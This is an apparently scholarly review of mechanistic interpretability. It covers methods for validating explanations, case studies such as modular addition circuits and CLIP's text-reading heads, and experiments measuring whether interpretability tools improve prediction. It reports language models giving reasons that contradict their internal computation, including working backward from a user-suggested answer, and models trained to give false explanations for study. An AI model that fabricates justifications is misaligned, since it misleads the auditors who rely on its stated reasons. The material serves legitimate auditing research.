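Two explanations that look different may be the same in substance, so counting explanations requires a criterion for when two are the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets them ask whether two networks work in the same way without first specifying how they work.

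Their test makes variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour. It then checks whether a network's internal activity resembles that of its own variants more than that of the other network. The score is near 1 if the comparison cannot distinguish the two networks and near 0 if it always can.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose methods they already knew. They designed six methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each method. Four methods sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. Networks that used the same method scored high when compared with each other. Networks that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with networks that used counting methods.

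They then compared real language models on the task of naming who receives something. Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The scores within families also give some support to Kästner and Crook's hope that findings will carry over between models, since researchers might be able to study a small Pythia model in place of one many times its size.

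The test does not remove the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. To make variants, researchers must already know which parts do not matter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this from circuits that others had found, and a different circuit could have given different variants. They also found that calling two explanations the same makes sense only at a chosen level of detail. For example, the bank's either-alone and not-both formulas flag the same applications, so they differ only if the steps in between matter.

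### Running the methods on random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Several methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Some heatmaps still look sensible after researchers scramble the network's weights. Sparse autoencoders find seemingly interpretable features in language models with random weights, which is a reason to be cautious about what such features mean, even if they help auditors.

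The paper's remedy is to run the same method on many random networks and see how often it does as well as on the real one. If B is the number of random networks and k is the number that score at least as high as the real network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A small p means that a random network would rarely score as well as the real one. With 100 random networks, 4 of which match the real one's score, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. The complicated maps of Sutter and colleagues would fail this test badly. If the real network and all 100 random ones scored 100%, p would be 101/101, or 1.

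The paper applies the test to probes, which work like the diagnostic classifiers in Zednik's example. At every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But they didn't do significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. When identifying parts of speech, such as noun or verb, probes on BERT beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers.

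The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the words and some remains after passing through random layers. The comparison measures what training added, which a researcher needs to know before saying that the network has learned to work something out.

A third test probed a small Pythia model for the locations of places around the world. The random versions kept the trained model's word representations and scrambled only the later layers. A probe on the word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. In the random versions, this fell to about 38% by the last layer, whereas the trained model's final layers did significantly better. So the model had learned something about geography beyond its word representations, but comparing it with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much its later layers contributed.

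Passing such a test does not make an explanation unique. The flagging network would easily beat most random networks on both formulas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them.

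### Assumptions that papers leave out

An intervention result supports a claim about a mechanism only under certain assumptions. Researchers who change part of a network and see its behaviour change usually assume that they did not activate another route that is normally idle. Those who explain a behaviour with autoencoder features assume that the features are the network's own units.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether researchers state such assumptions. One person coded ten papers, including the autoencoder study by Bricken and colleagues. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed them partly and four did not state them. Five treated a good score on some measure, such as how well a circuit reproduces the network's outputs, as enough to support a causal claim. Only two clearly separated the score from the claim, and both were mainly critiques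 of existing methods.

In one critique, Makelov and colleagues changed a network's activity along what looked like the right direction and got the expected behaviour, but a different direction produced the same change. Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a large autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which adds to doubts about whether autoencoders find a network's basic units.

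Lin and Liu chose the ten papers in their audit deliberately and say that the results do not show how common the problem is. They also had two people code 30 papers and reported that none had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have known what sections the papers contained. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how much a paper disclosed. The audit is better evidence that some prominent papers skip this step than that nearly all do.

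Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions it needs, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. Readers could then see what an explanation depends on, although these steps would not make it unique.

### Which replies meet which results

Researchers can avoid the theorem of Sutter and colleagues by restricting the maps, for example to linear ones, which have little capacity to carry out the algorithm themselves. Some evidence supports the restriction to linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody then knew of a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found non-linear representations in smaller networks.

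The restriction is still an assumption about how networks store information, and a mechanism that violates it could go undetected. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task. And restricting the maps doesn't rule out either formula for the flagging network, because both pass with the simplest maps, from single neurons to single variables.

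Choosing the simplest explanation, another common reply, would remove circuits with useless extra parts, but Méloux and colleagues found that it still left more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example. Suppose a network copies one input into two units, A and B, and gives a positive output if either is on. Either unit alone accounts for every output, and because the units are identical, neither explanation is simpler.

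More interventions can settle this case. If a researcher switches A on when the input is off, the output turns positive, which the explanation with B alone does not predict. That leaves only the explanation with both units, which is the most complex of the three. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations.

Testing predictions on new cases is a better answer to Sutter and colleagues. Their map for the naming task did well on new sentences with familiar names but badly on names it had not seen in training, so the new cases have to differ enough from the training cases. This test can't help with XOR, because both formulas are correct on all four possible inputs. It is more useful for networks with many inputs, where an unusual case, like the applicant with 13 late payments, can distinguish between two explanations that had looked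 equally good.

The remaining reply is that several explanations can be true at once. This works well for the flagging network, because the either-alone formula describes its first hidden layer, the not-both formula describes its second, and a full account would include both. The two formulas are also useful for making different changes to the network. An engineer who wanted to flag every applicant with at least one reported default could force n to zero, while one who wanted to ignore defaults that only the second agency reports could force q to zero.

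Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest looking for whatever stays the same across levels and versions of a network. They cite studies in which a circuit's overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, although the parts that carried it out changed. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that mechanistic research works at the wrong level when it treats low-level components as the variables of an explanation. A higher-level description could treat A and B as one variable, and the question of which one was responsible would no longer arise.

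This reply does not solve Franklin-Hall's problem of which parts and levels make a good explanation. It also cannot reconcile explanations that predict different results for the same intervention, as A alone and B alone do, so an auditor who accepts several explanations still has to reject the false ones. Nor does it defend an algorithm that matches a random network only because the map itself performs all the computation.

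### How far the results extend to large models

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that a perfect map exists, which rules out arguing that a network follows an algorithm just because some map between them exists. The theorem does not show that anyone could find the perfect map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Nor does it count against a particular linear map that a researcher has tested carefully.

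The counts from small networks are harder to extend to large language models, which Méloux and colleagues accept are very different from the networks they studied. They found more explanations in larger networks and fewer in networks with more tasks. A large language model is much larger and does many more tasks, so it could have far more or far fewer rival explanations than a small network, and nobody can count them by exhaustive search. Still, anyone who claims that the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

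Random comparisons are easier to extend to large models. The published tests used BERT and a small Pythia model, but researchers can test a larger model without retraining it, for example by randomly rotating the activations of one layer or shuffling the labels that a probe has to predict. These comparisons can reveal that a method would have found its explanation even in randomized data. Researchers still have to search for rival explanations to learn whether a good one is unique.

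## Case reports of reverse-engineered networks

Even if rival explanations are always possible, people can still ask how good the best explanation of a particular network is. Much of the evidence comes from case reports, in which a team explains something one trained network does and publishes the tests that support the explanation. As in medicine, a case report can show that something happens but not how often.

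### Small algorithms recovered almost whole

The ten curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 each respond most strongly to curves of a different orientation. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces these neurons' inputs back through five layers and finds a circuit with more than 50,000 parameters. Kästner and Crook quote the paper's remark that a few English sentences are enough to describe the circuit's algorithm.

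To check whether the neurons detected curves in general or only a few particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves. The neurons responded regardless of the curves' colour or fill. The researchers also made a copy of the circuit by hand, using a small program to set the weights, and its neurons roughly matched the trained ones over a range of curve sizes and orientations.

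This explanation lets people predict how the ten neurons will respond to a new curve. But it covers only about 1% of InceptionV1's several million parameters, and its account of that part is incomplete. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, ran sparse autoencoders on the same early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones. Nobody had noticed them by examining one neuron at a time, and the handmade copy could not have revealed the gaps because its designers built it to match the neurons they already knew.

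The explanation of a much smaller network is more complete. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind most language models. They trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping round to 0 at 113. So 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113, just as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

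The network adds by combining rotations. For each of five frequencies w, its first weights turn a number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input, then work with the 512 neurons to combine the points for a and b:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

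The last weights compare the result with every possible answer c, and give each one a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ αk·cos(wk(a + b − c)), where wk = 2πk/113

Here k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and αk is the weight of each frequency. The network's answer is the c with the highest score.

For 70 + 60, a + b − c equals 113 when c is the right answer. That is a whole number of turns around every circle, so all five cosines are 1. The table compares the right answer with two wrong ones, giving every frequency a weight of 1 for simplicity.

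| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With only the frequency k = 14, the network could hardly tell 25 from 17. The other frequencies separate them.

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made performance significantly worse, whereas removing everything else reduced the average loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each based on one frequency, and accuracy did not change. The other 79 neurons fitted such formulas less well, and the version with only the five frequencies outperformed the original, so the two cannot be doing exactly the same thing. Still,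 the account covers nearly everything the network does, unlike the account of the curve circuit.

The explanation also helped clarify "grokking", in which networks like this one first memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, start getting new sums right. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training. The circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, while results on new sums were still poor. Those results improved suddenly after about 9,400 passes, as the network shed what it had memorised. The explanation revealed gradual progress that the test results had not shown. It didn't let the researchers predict when the jump would come, and they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track.

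Multiplication with the same wrap-around seemed to require a messier method, because the usual analysis found all the frequencies in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the analysis, which used coordinates suited to addition. When numbers wrap round at a prime, every number except zero is a power of a single base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, with the prime 7 and the base 3, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which wraps round to 5. In coordinates based on the exponents, the network uses only a few frequencies and multiplies by adding exponents.

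This result bears on the worry that networks use alien concepts, because when researchers can't find a readable algorithm, one may still exist in coordinates they haven't tried. In this case, though, mathematicians had long known how to turn multiplication into addition. Nobody has a comparable theory of creditworthiness that an auditor could use to choose coordinates.

### A mistake explained and repaired

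Kästner and Crook's example of the labelled apple goes back to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), where the label read "iPod", not "phone". Goh, Olah and colleagues found neurons in the late layers of CLIP's image encoder that respond to one subject in several forms. One responds to spiders, to Spider-Man and to a picture of the word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and to "$$$". If later steps get much the same signal from the writing as from the object, writing on a picture can override what the picture shows.

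Goh and colleagues tested this by adding text to 1,000 photographs, which changed 7% or 8% of the pixels. CLIP classified 95% of the pictures as waste containers when the text was "trash", nearly half as Siamese cats when it was "meow", and 36% as piggy banks when it was "$$$". The researchers had chosen these words by looking at what particular neurons respond to, which gave them less obvious ways to cause the mistake. A tester who tried only the names of CLIP's categories would have missed all three. But the researchers found "iPod", the most famous example, through that simpler search, so it is not the best evidence for looking inside the network.

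These tests changed only the pictures, not the neurons, so they did not establish which parts of the network transmit the writing's influence. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *Dyslexify*, using later, transformer-based versions of CLIP. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell on it. A few heads in the second half of the network stood out. Gradually reducing the attention these heads gave to the image gradually weakened the writing's effect.

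They then switched off the highest-scoring heads one at a time, skipping any whose removal didn't help with labelled pictures, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point. They didn't need to remove more than about a tenth of the heads in any version. Accuracy on pictures with misleading labels rose by 17 to 22 points in the main test, and accuracy on ordinary pictures never fell by more than 1.7 points.

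They also tried the repair on a medical model, built on CLIP, that classifies skin lesions. Misleading text added to a picture could make the model call a malignant lesion benign, and reduced its accuracy in detecting melanoma by up to 22%. Switching off the text-reading heads raised accuracy on the altered pictures by up to 19.3%, and also helped slightly with unaltered pictures in three of the four datasets.

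This is the most practical result among the cases, but it rests on quite a shallow explanation, because Hufe and colleagues know which heads pass on the writing but not how those heads recognise words. The repair also blocks only one route, and writing may still get through in some larger systems that take information from CLIP at other points. Engineers can evidently fix a fault once they have found the parts responsible, without a full account of how those parts work.

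An auditor who looked inside a model for something like birthplace might also find neurons like those in CLIP. Goh and colleagues describe neurons for regions of the world, some of which partly respond to ethnicity, and a neuron that responds to both "terrorism" and "Islam". They add that a neuron for a sensitive topic does not necessarily make a network prejudiced. The auditor would still have to change such a neuron's activity and see whether any decisions changed.

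An auditor who finds no neuron for birthplace cannot conclude that a lending model does not use that information. In OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the researchers could interpret 38 of the 50 neurons they sampled, while 9 responded to several unrelated things and they could not interpret the other 3. CLIP could often identify staff members' photographs as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the network stored the information in a more complicated pattern.

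### Features and circuits in language models

Bricken and colleagues used their sparse autoencoder to look for such patterns in a one-layer language model. Rabiza reports that they trained the autoencoder on activations from 8 billion data points. The features included ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements, and artificially activating a feature changed the model's output in predictable ways.

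The result is like a dictionary. It covers a whole layer of the model, except what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, but it doesn't explain how the model carries out any particular task. The model was also too simple to do much that needed explaining. Researchers soon applied the method to larger models and, according to Barez and colleagues, were extracting features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

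The next step was to find how features affect one another. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The researchers first trained a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model, a technique they explain in a companion paper on their Transformer Circuits Thread. They then graphed, one prompt at a time, how the replacement's features affect one another and the next word. Because the graph describes the replacement, they used it to form hypotheses, which they tested by changing features in Claude itself.

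One prompt asked for 36 + 59. The graph contained two main routes, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. Some of the same parts were active in very different contexts, such as working out the year a journal volume appeared. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it instead described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

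In another example, a user suggested an answer to a calculation that was too hard for Claude. According to a comment on Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude first settled on the final number and then found steps that led to it. Its written working looked like an ordinary calculation.

In both examples, evidence from inside the model contradicted the reasons it gave. Neither involved a decision about a person, but a language model that assessed loan applications could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the file contained a manager's note suggesting that Ana should not get her loan. The model might start from the refusal and then write reasons to fit, all based on true facts about her. An auditor who read only the reasons could not tell that this had happened. The auditor could find out by running the application again without the note, but only if they suspected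 the note.

The medical case is closer to a real decision, although the patient was invented. She was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. The researchers asked Claude which other symptom to ask about, and it suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a different diagnosis.

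The intervention makes this persuasive evidence that Claude used a diagnosis it had not written down. A doctor could have guessed this, since visual disturbances are a well-known symptom of pre-eclampsia. The method would be more valuable if it showed that Claude had relied on something a doctor would not expect or approve of.

Anthropic's researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs leave out much of the computation, including what determines which earlier words the attention heads draw on. Researchers rarely report how often a method disappoints them, and it is useful when they do. But "satisfying" is their own judgement, and since they chose the prompts, the proportion could easily be lower for cases someone else picked, such as a bank's disputed refusals.

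### Tractable behaviours and partial coverage

Researchers tend to study features and networks that they expect to be able to explain. *Curve Detectors*, which preceded the work on the circuit, says that curves are easy to generate artificially and seem only slightly more complex than edges, which most researchers already agreed networks detect. The adding network was convenient because it had a single task with a definite right answer and only 12,769 possible sums, so Nanda and colleagues could check them all.

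Starting with easy cases is sensible, because a method that can't explain how a network detects curves is unlikely to explain how one assesses credit risk. But successes on easy cases don't show how often attempts to explain a network will succeed. Teams that fail may not publish, so a reader who sees only the successes will be too optimistic. Apart from Anthropic's estimate, these reports give little idea of how often the researchers failed.

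Explanations also tend to be least complete for the models people most want explained. Nanda and colleagues explained almost all of a network that adds two numbers. They say this took a lot of manual work, and larger models use bigger and more numerous circuits for much harder tasks. Researchers could partly explain some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses to individual prompts. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

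Partial coverage is a bigger problem for some purposes than for others. Hufe and colleagues needed to find only enough text-reading heads to improve accuracy, and they could measure the improvement. But an auditor who wants to confirm that a lending model never uses birthplace needs to know every way birthplace could affect the score.

The cases support Rabiza's modest claim that mechanistic research can uncover things simpler techniques may overlook, such as the gradual formation of the adding circuit. They don't support Kästner and Crook's more ambitious hope of understanding how a complex system works as a whole. Researchers understand only one of the networks here in that way, and nobody would use it to make decisions.

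### From a subtask to a decision

Most of the cases, like the curve circuit, explain a step towards an output rather than the output itself. Hufe and colleagues explain how writing in an image can distort a diagnosis of melanoma, but not why the model considers a mole malignant when the image contains no writing. The equivalent in the loan network would be understanding h2 without knowing about h1 or the weights that combine them. An engineer could then stop late payments from affecting scores, but she couldn't explain why some people with several late payments still get loans.

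Anthropic's graphs are an improvement because they run from a prompt to the next word. But a graph that leaves out much of the computation may leave out the factor an auditor cares about most. Suppose a patient's name, as well as her symptoms, influenced which question Claude suggested. A graph could correctly show the route through pre-eclampsia and still miss the route through her name. Suppressing the pre-eclampsia features would change the answer whether or not the name had an influence, so the auditor would also have to change the name to detect the omission.

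Real decisions also involve more text than these examples. A language model assessing a loan application might read several pages and write hundreds of words before recommending a refusal, and each word would have its own graph. Someone would have to decide which of those words determined the recommendation. If the outcome was in effect fixed before the model wrote anything, as seems to have happened when the user suggested an answer, the graph for the word "refuse" might be much less informative than an earlier one.

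### Findings that carry over to other models

Explaining networks would take much less work if researchers could reuse what they learned from one network on others. The evidence that they can is mixed, even for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar results when they varied the prime, the number of layers and the amount of training data. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that other changes to the training settings produced different circuits. One-layer networks without attention used as many frequencies as they could. For a prime of 113, that would be 56, whereas the transformer used five. The paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that the different circuits share.

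A shared algorithm would help people understand how networks add, but it would be less helpful for changing a particular network. An engineer who knew only the abstract algorithm would still have to find out which frequencies her network used before she could remove one.

The text-reading heads are a more encouraging example. Hufe and colleagues found them in five sizes of CLIP, always in the second half of the network. But they selected the heads again for each version, using pictures of skin lesions for the melanoma model. They reused the search method and a rough idea of where to look, but not a list of specific heads.

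A model's size may also affect how much it relies on each mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both shared and language-specific circuits to handle different languages, and that the shared circuits are more prominent than in a smaller, less capable model. Someone who had studied only the smaller model would have recognised both kinds of circuit in the larger one but underestimated how much it shares between languages. Auditors who move to another bank's model, or to a new version of the same model, should expect to save time looking for mechanisms but will still have to test the ones they find.

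## Controlled experiments on whether looking inside improves prediction

A case report can show that a team explained part of a network, but not whether the team could have predicted the network's behaviour equally well without examining its internals. To test this, researchers give one investigator a record of what a model did and ask for predictions about cases outside that record. They give a second, equally capable investigator the same task and record, plus the output of a tool that examines the model's internals. The difference between the two scores is the tool's uplift. If investigators are right 75% of the time without the tool and 80% with it, the uplift is 5 percentage points.

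Most of the investigators in these experiments are language models. They can attempt the same task many times without remembering the answer, whereas a human team cannot repeat the test once it has learned the secret of the model under study.

### What asking the model already reveals

A badly designed comparison can make an interpretability tool look better than it is. Suppose a language model assesses loan applications and will truthfully say, if asked, that it penalises late payments. An auditor who discovers this by studying the model's internal features is right, but she could have learned it by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the "elicitation confounder". They argue that a tool deserves credit only for what it adds beyond the model's answers and its explanations of them.

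They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. D is the record of examples, V is the model's own explanation, W is the tool's output, X is a new input and Y is the model's answer to it. Acc* is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in the brackets and the new input. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½·I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I measures how much information the tool's output adds about the answer for someone who already has everything else. If it adds none, I is zero and the tool cannot improve on the best prediction possible without it.

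This limit applies to ideal predictors. A real investigator may overlook something in the record, and a tool that only draws attention to it would still raise their score. So a higher score in an experiment does not prove that the tool supplied new information.

### Hidden rules with known answers

Zhong and colleagues built Pando to control what a model reveals about itself. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, so that each followed its own hidden rule. Every input has ten fields, and the model answers yes or no. Depending on the model, the question is whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a safety policy.

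Each rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of the ten fields. A tree of depth one checks a single condition, such as whether the car is used. A deeper tree checks another condition after each result. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of test inputs, so they knew almost exactly why each model answered as it did.

A third of the models learned to give a true reason after each answer, a third a false reason, and a third no reason. In one example from the safety scenario, the real rule depends on low oversight, switched-off logging and a high risk estimate. A model trained to give false reasons instead cites an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score. The false reasons never mention a field that the real rule uses.

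The investigator, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, received ten randomly chosen inputs with the studied model's answers. Depending on the condition, it also received one tool's output for those inputs, or the start of the explanation the studied model gave when prompted with "yes, because" or "no, because". The investigator inferred a rule from this material, and another OpenAI model applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of those predictions that matched the studied model's answers.

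| What the investigator had besides the ten examples | Models that give no reason | Models that give true reasons | Models that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Attribution by relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Attribution by gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
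| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |

The margin of error on each figure is about 2 points either way. When models gave true reasons, reading those reasons worked better than any internal tool, even though the investigator saw only the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of each reason. Reading false reasons was slightly worse than having no help at all. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably improve prediction in any column.

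Both tools that helped were forms of attribution. A gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for "yes" over "no" changes as its input changes, much like Ana's slopes in the loan network. Relevance patching adjusts this calculation, using special rules to pass relevance backwards through the layers. Both require access to the model's weights, and researchers originally proposed relevance patching as a way to find circuits. But in Pando the investigator received only a score for each input field, with no account of the parts in between, so the simpler kind of explanation helped more than the mechanistic kind.

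The uplift from attribution was modest and depended on how much else the investigator knew. With three examples, relevance patching raised accuracy by about 10 points for models that gave no reasons or false ones, but this gain shrank as the number of examples grew. With ten examples and rules of depth four, every method's accuracy was close to 60%, although relevance patching was still much better at identifying which fields were in the rule.

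Zhong and colleagues also tested a program that used no language model and no internal tool. It generated 200,000 possible decision trees, discarded those that disagreed with the ten examples, and predicted by a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns, nearly matching relevance patching on models with false reasons. The program's design relied on the rules being decision trees, which an auditor of a real system would not know. Still, GPT-5.1 evidently did not use all the information in the examples, and part of a tool's uplift could come from compensating for that.

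But relevance patching seems to add information of its own. For models that gave no reasons, Zhong and colleagues scored how well each method identified the fields in the rule, penalising both missed fields and wrong ones. Relevance patching scored 78.4%, the voting program 68.0%, and the investigator with only the examples 61.6%.

### Why attribution helped and the other tools did not

One of the car models followed a simple rule and output "yes" for any used car. It output "yes" for a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower and a price of $37,259. Relevance patching gave condition the highest score, 7.85, followed by price at 6.82 and year at 4.80. Colour came last at 0.91.

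Condition correctly ranked first with a score of 7.85, but price, which the rule ignores, was close behind at 6.82. Price tends to score highly whether or not the rule uses it. Across 80 car models, its average score was 7.3 when it was not in the rule and 15.7 when it was. The averages for condition were 2.5 and 9.0. So 7.85 is a high score for condition, while 6.82 is ordinary for price when the rule ignores it. The investigator did not have these averages and had to judge from the scores for its ten examples.

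The other tools gave the investigator much less useful evidence. When prompted for a reason, the model produced nothing after "yes, because". The logit lens, which translates a layer's activity into the words the model would favour if it stopped there, showed "yes" emerging about halfway through the network, but not why. The sparse autoencoder features that most affected the answer had descriptions such as "code structure and related programming concepts". Another version of the tool kept only features with car-related descriptions. Some of these mentioned condition, but others mentioned BMWs, car models and safety, and the investigator could not tell which had affected the decision.

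Zhong and colleagues looked for the same pattern across the 80 car models, using the five fields that take one of two values, such as new or used. They examined what made each tool's scores for these fields vary. Scores that depend mostly on which field is being scored reflect what the input is about, while scores that depend mostly on whether the field is in the rule reflect what the decision depends on.

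| Tool | Variation explained by which field it is | Further variation explained by whether the field is in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features, favouring unusual ones | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, chosen by gradients | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The accuracy comparison used the autoencoder features in the last row. Their descriptions hardly ever mentioned a car field, so an investigator who read them would have learned little about which fields mattered. This result partly reflects the quality of the descriptions, because Zhong and colleagues scored each field by adding up the activations of the features whose descriptions mentioned it. The score would have missed a feature that affected the decision but was poorly described.

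The analysis left out circuit tracing, so it cannot explain why that tool failed. A circuit graph is supposed to show what affects what, which is what the investigator needed to know. But the graphs were so large that Zhong and colleagues filtered them and cut them to about 200,000 tokens. The useful connections may have been missing, or the investigator may have been unable to find them.

Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator, to see whether a better tool was easy to find. The agent tried 78 versions, including some with autoencoder features and some with attention weights. The best one beat relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points, and it still relied on attribution.

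### Limits of the Pando models

Pando's rules are short and use fields with clear labels. A bank's network might depend on something that no field names, such as an inferred birthplace, and a score for each field would not reveal it directly. The investigators also could not choose their own examples, whereas an auditor who suspected the used-car rule could change only "used" to "new" and see whether the answer changed. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting investigators choose examples in future versions.

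They consider the failure of most tools in such a favourable setting a bad sign for harder cases. That is reasonable for this kind of question, but the setting may have been less favourable than it appeared. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training on the hidden rules had damaged the models' other abilities. For 80 of the car models that gave no reasons, they retrained the original Gemma on the same rules with a gentler method. A judge could tell the first set's written reasoning on maths problems from the original Gemma's about 77% of the time, compared with 53% to 58% for the retrained set. Guessing would give 50%.

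The damage seems to matter for at least one tool, the logit lens, which tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Changes in model quality accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. This is a correlation, but some of Pando's negative results could reflect damaged models as well as weak tools.

Wang and colleagues also ran the same investigator five times, with relevance patching, on one model with a depth-three rule. It inferred a different rule nearly every time, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Averaging over 240 models smooths out such differences, but a bank's auditor has only one model to examine and might see only one run.

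### Predicting what an edit will change

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that researchers had not planted, unlike the rules in Pando's models. They ran language models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent pick out responses that seemed odd. The agent then edited the prompts to find out what caused the oddity.

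In one case, Gemma 3 27B, a larger Google model, was explaining code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the function actually returns 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the mistake.

For each edit, a predictor read the original conversation and a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was 15 points or less, leaving out the cases in between. The false claims were plausible because they came from edits that the agent had chosen as worth trying.

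Some predictors could also call a tool up to five times. Sparse autoencoders listed the active features at chosen points in the text. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, responded to any question the predictor asked. A natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe activations in words, wrote a short description of each activation.

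None of the tools helped. For 1,294 claims about Gemma, the table shows how often a predictor would give a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
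| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Karvonen and colleagues also found no improvement on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, and neither did having another AI model spend a night improving the prompts. For Gemini, two of the tools made the predictions considerably worse.

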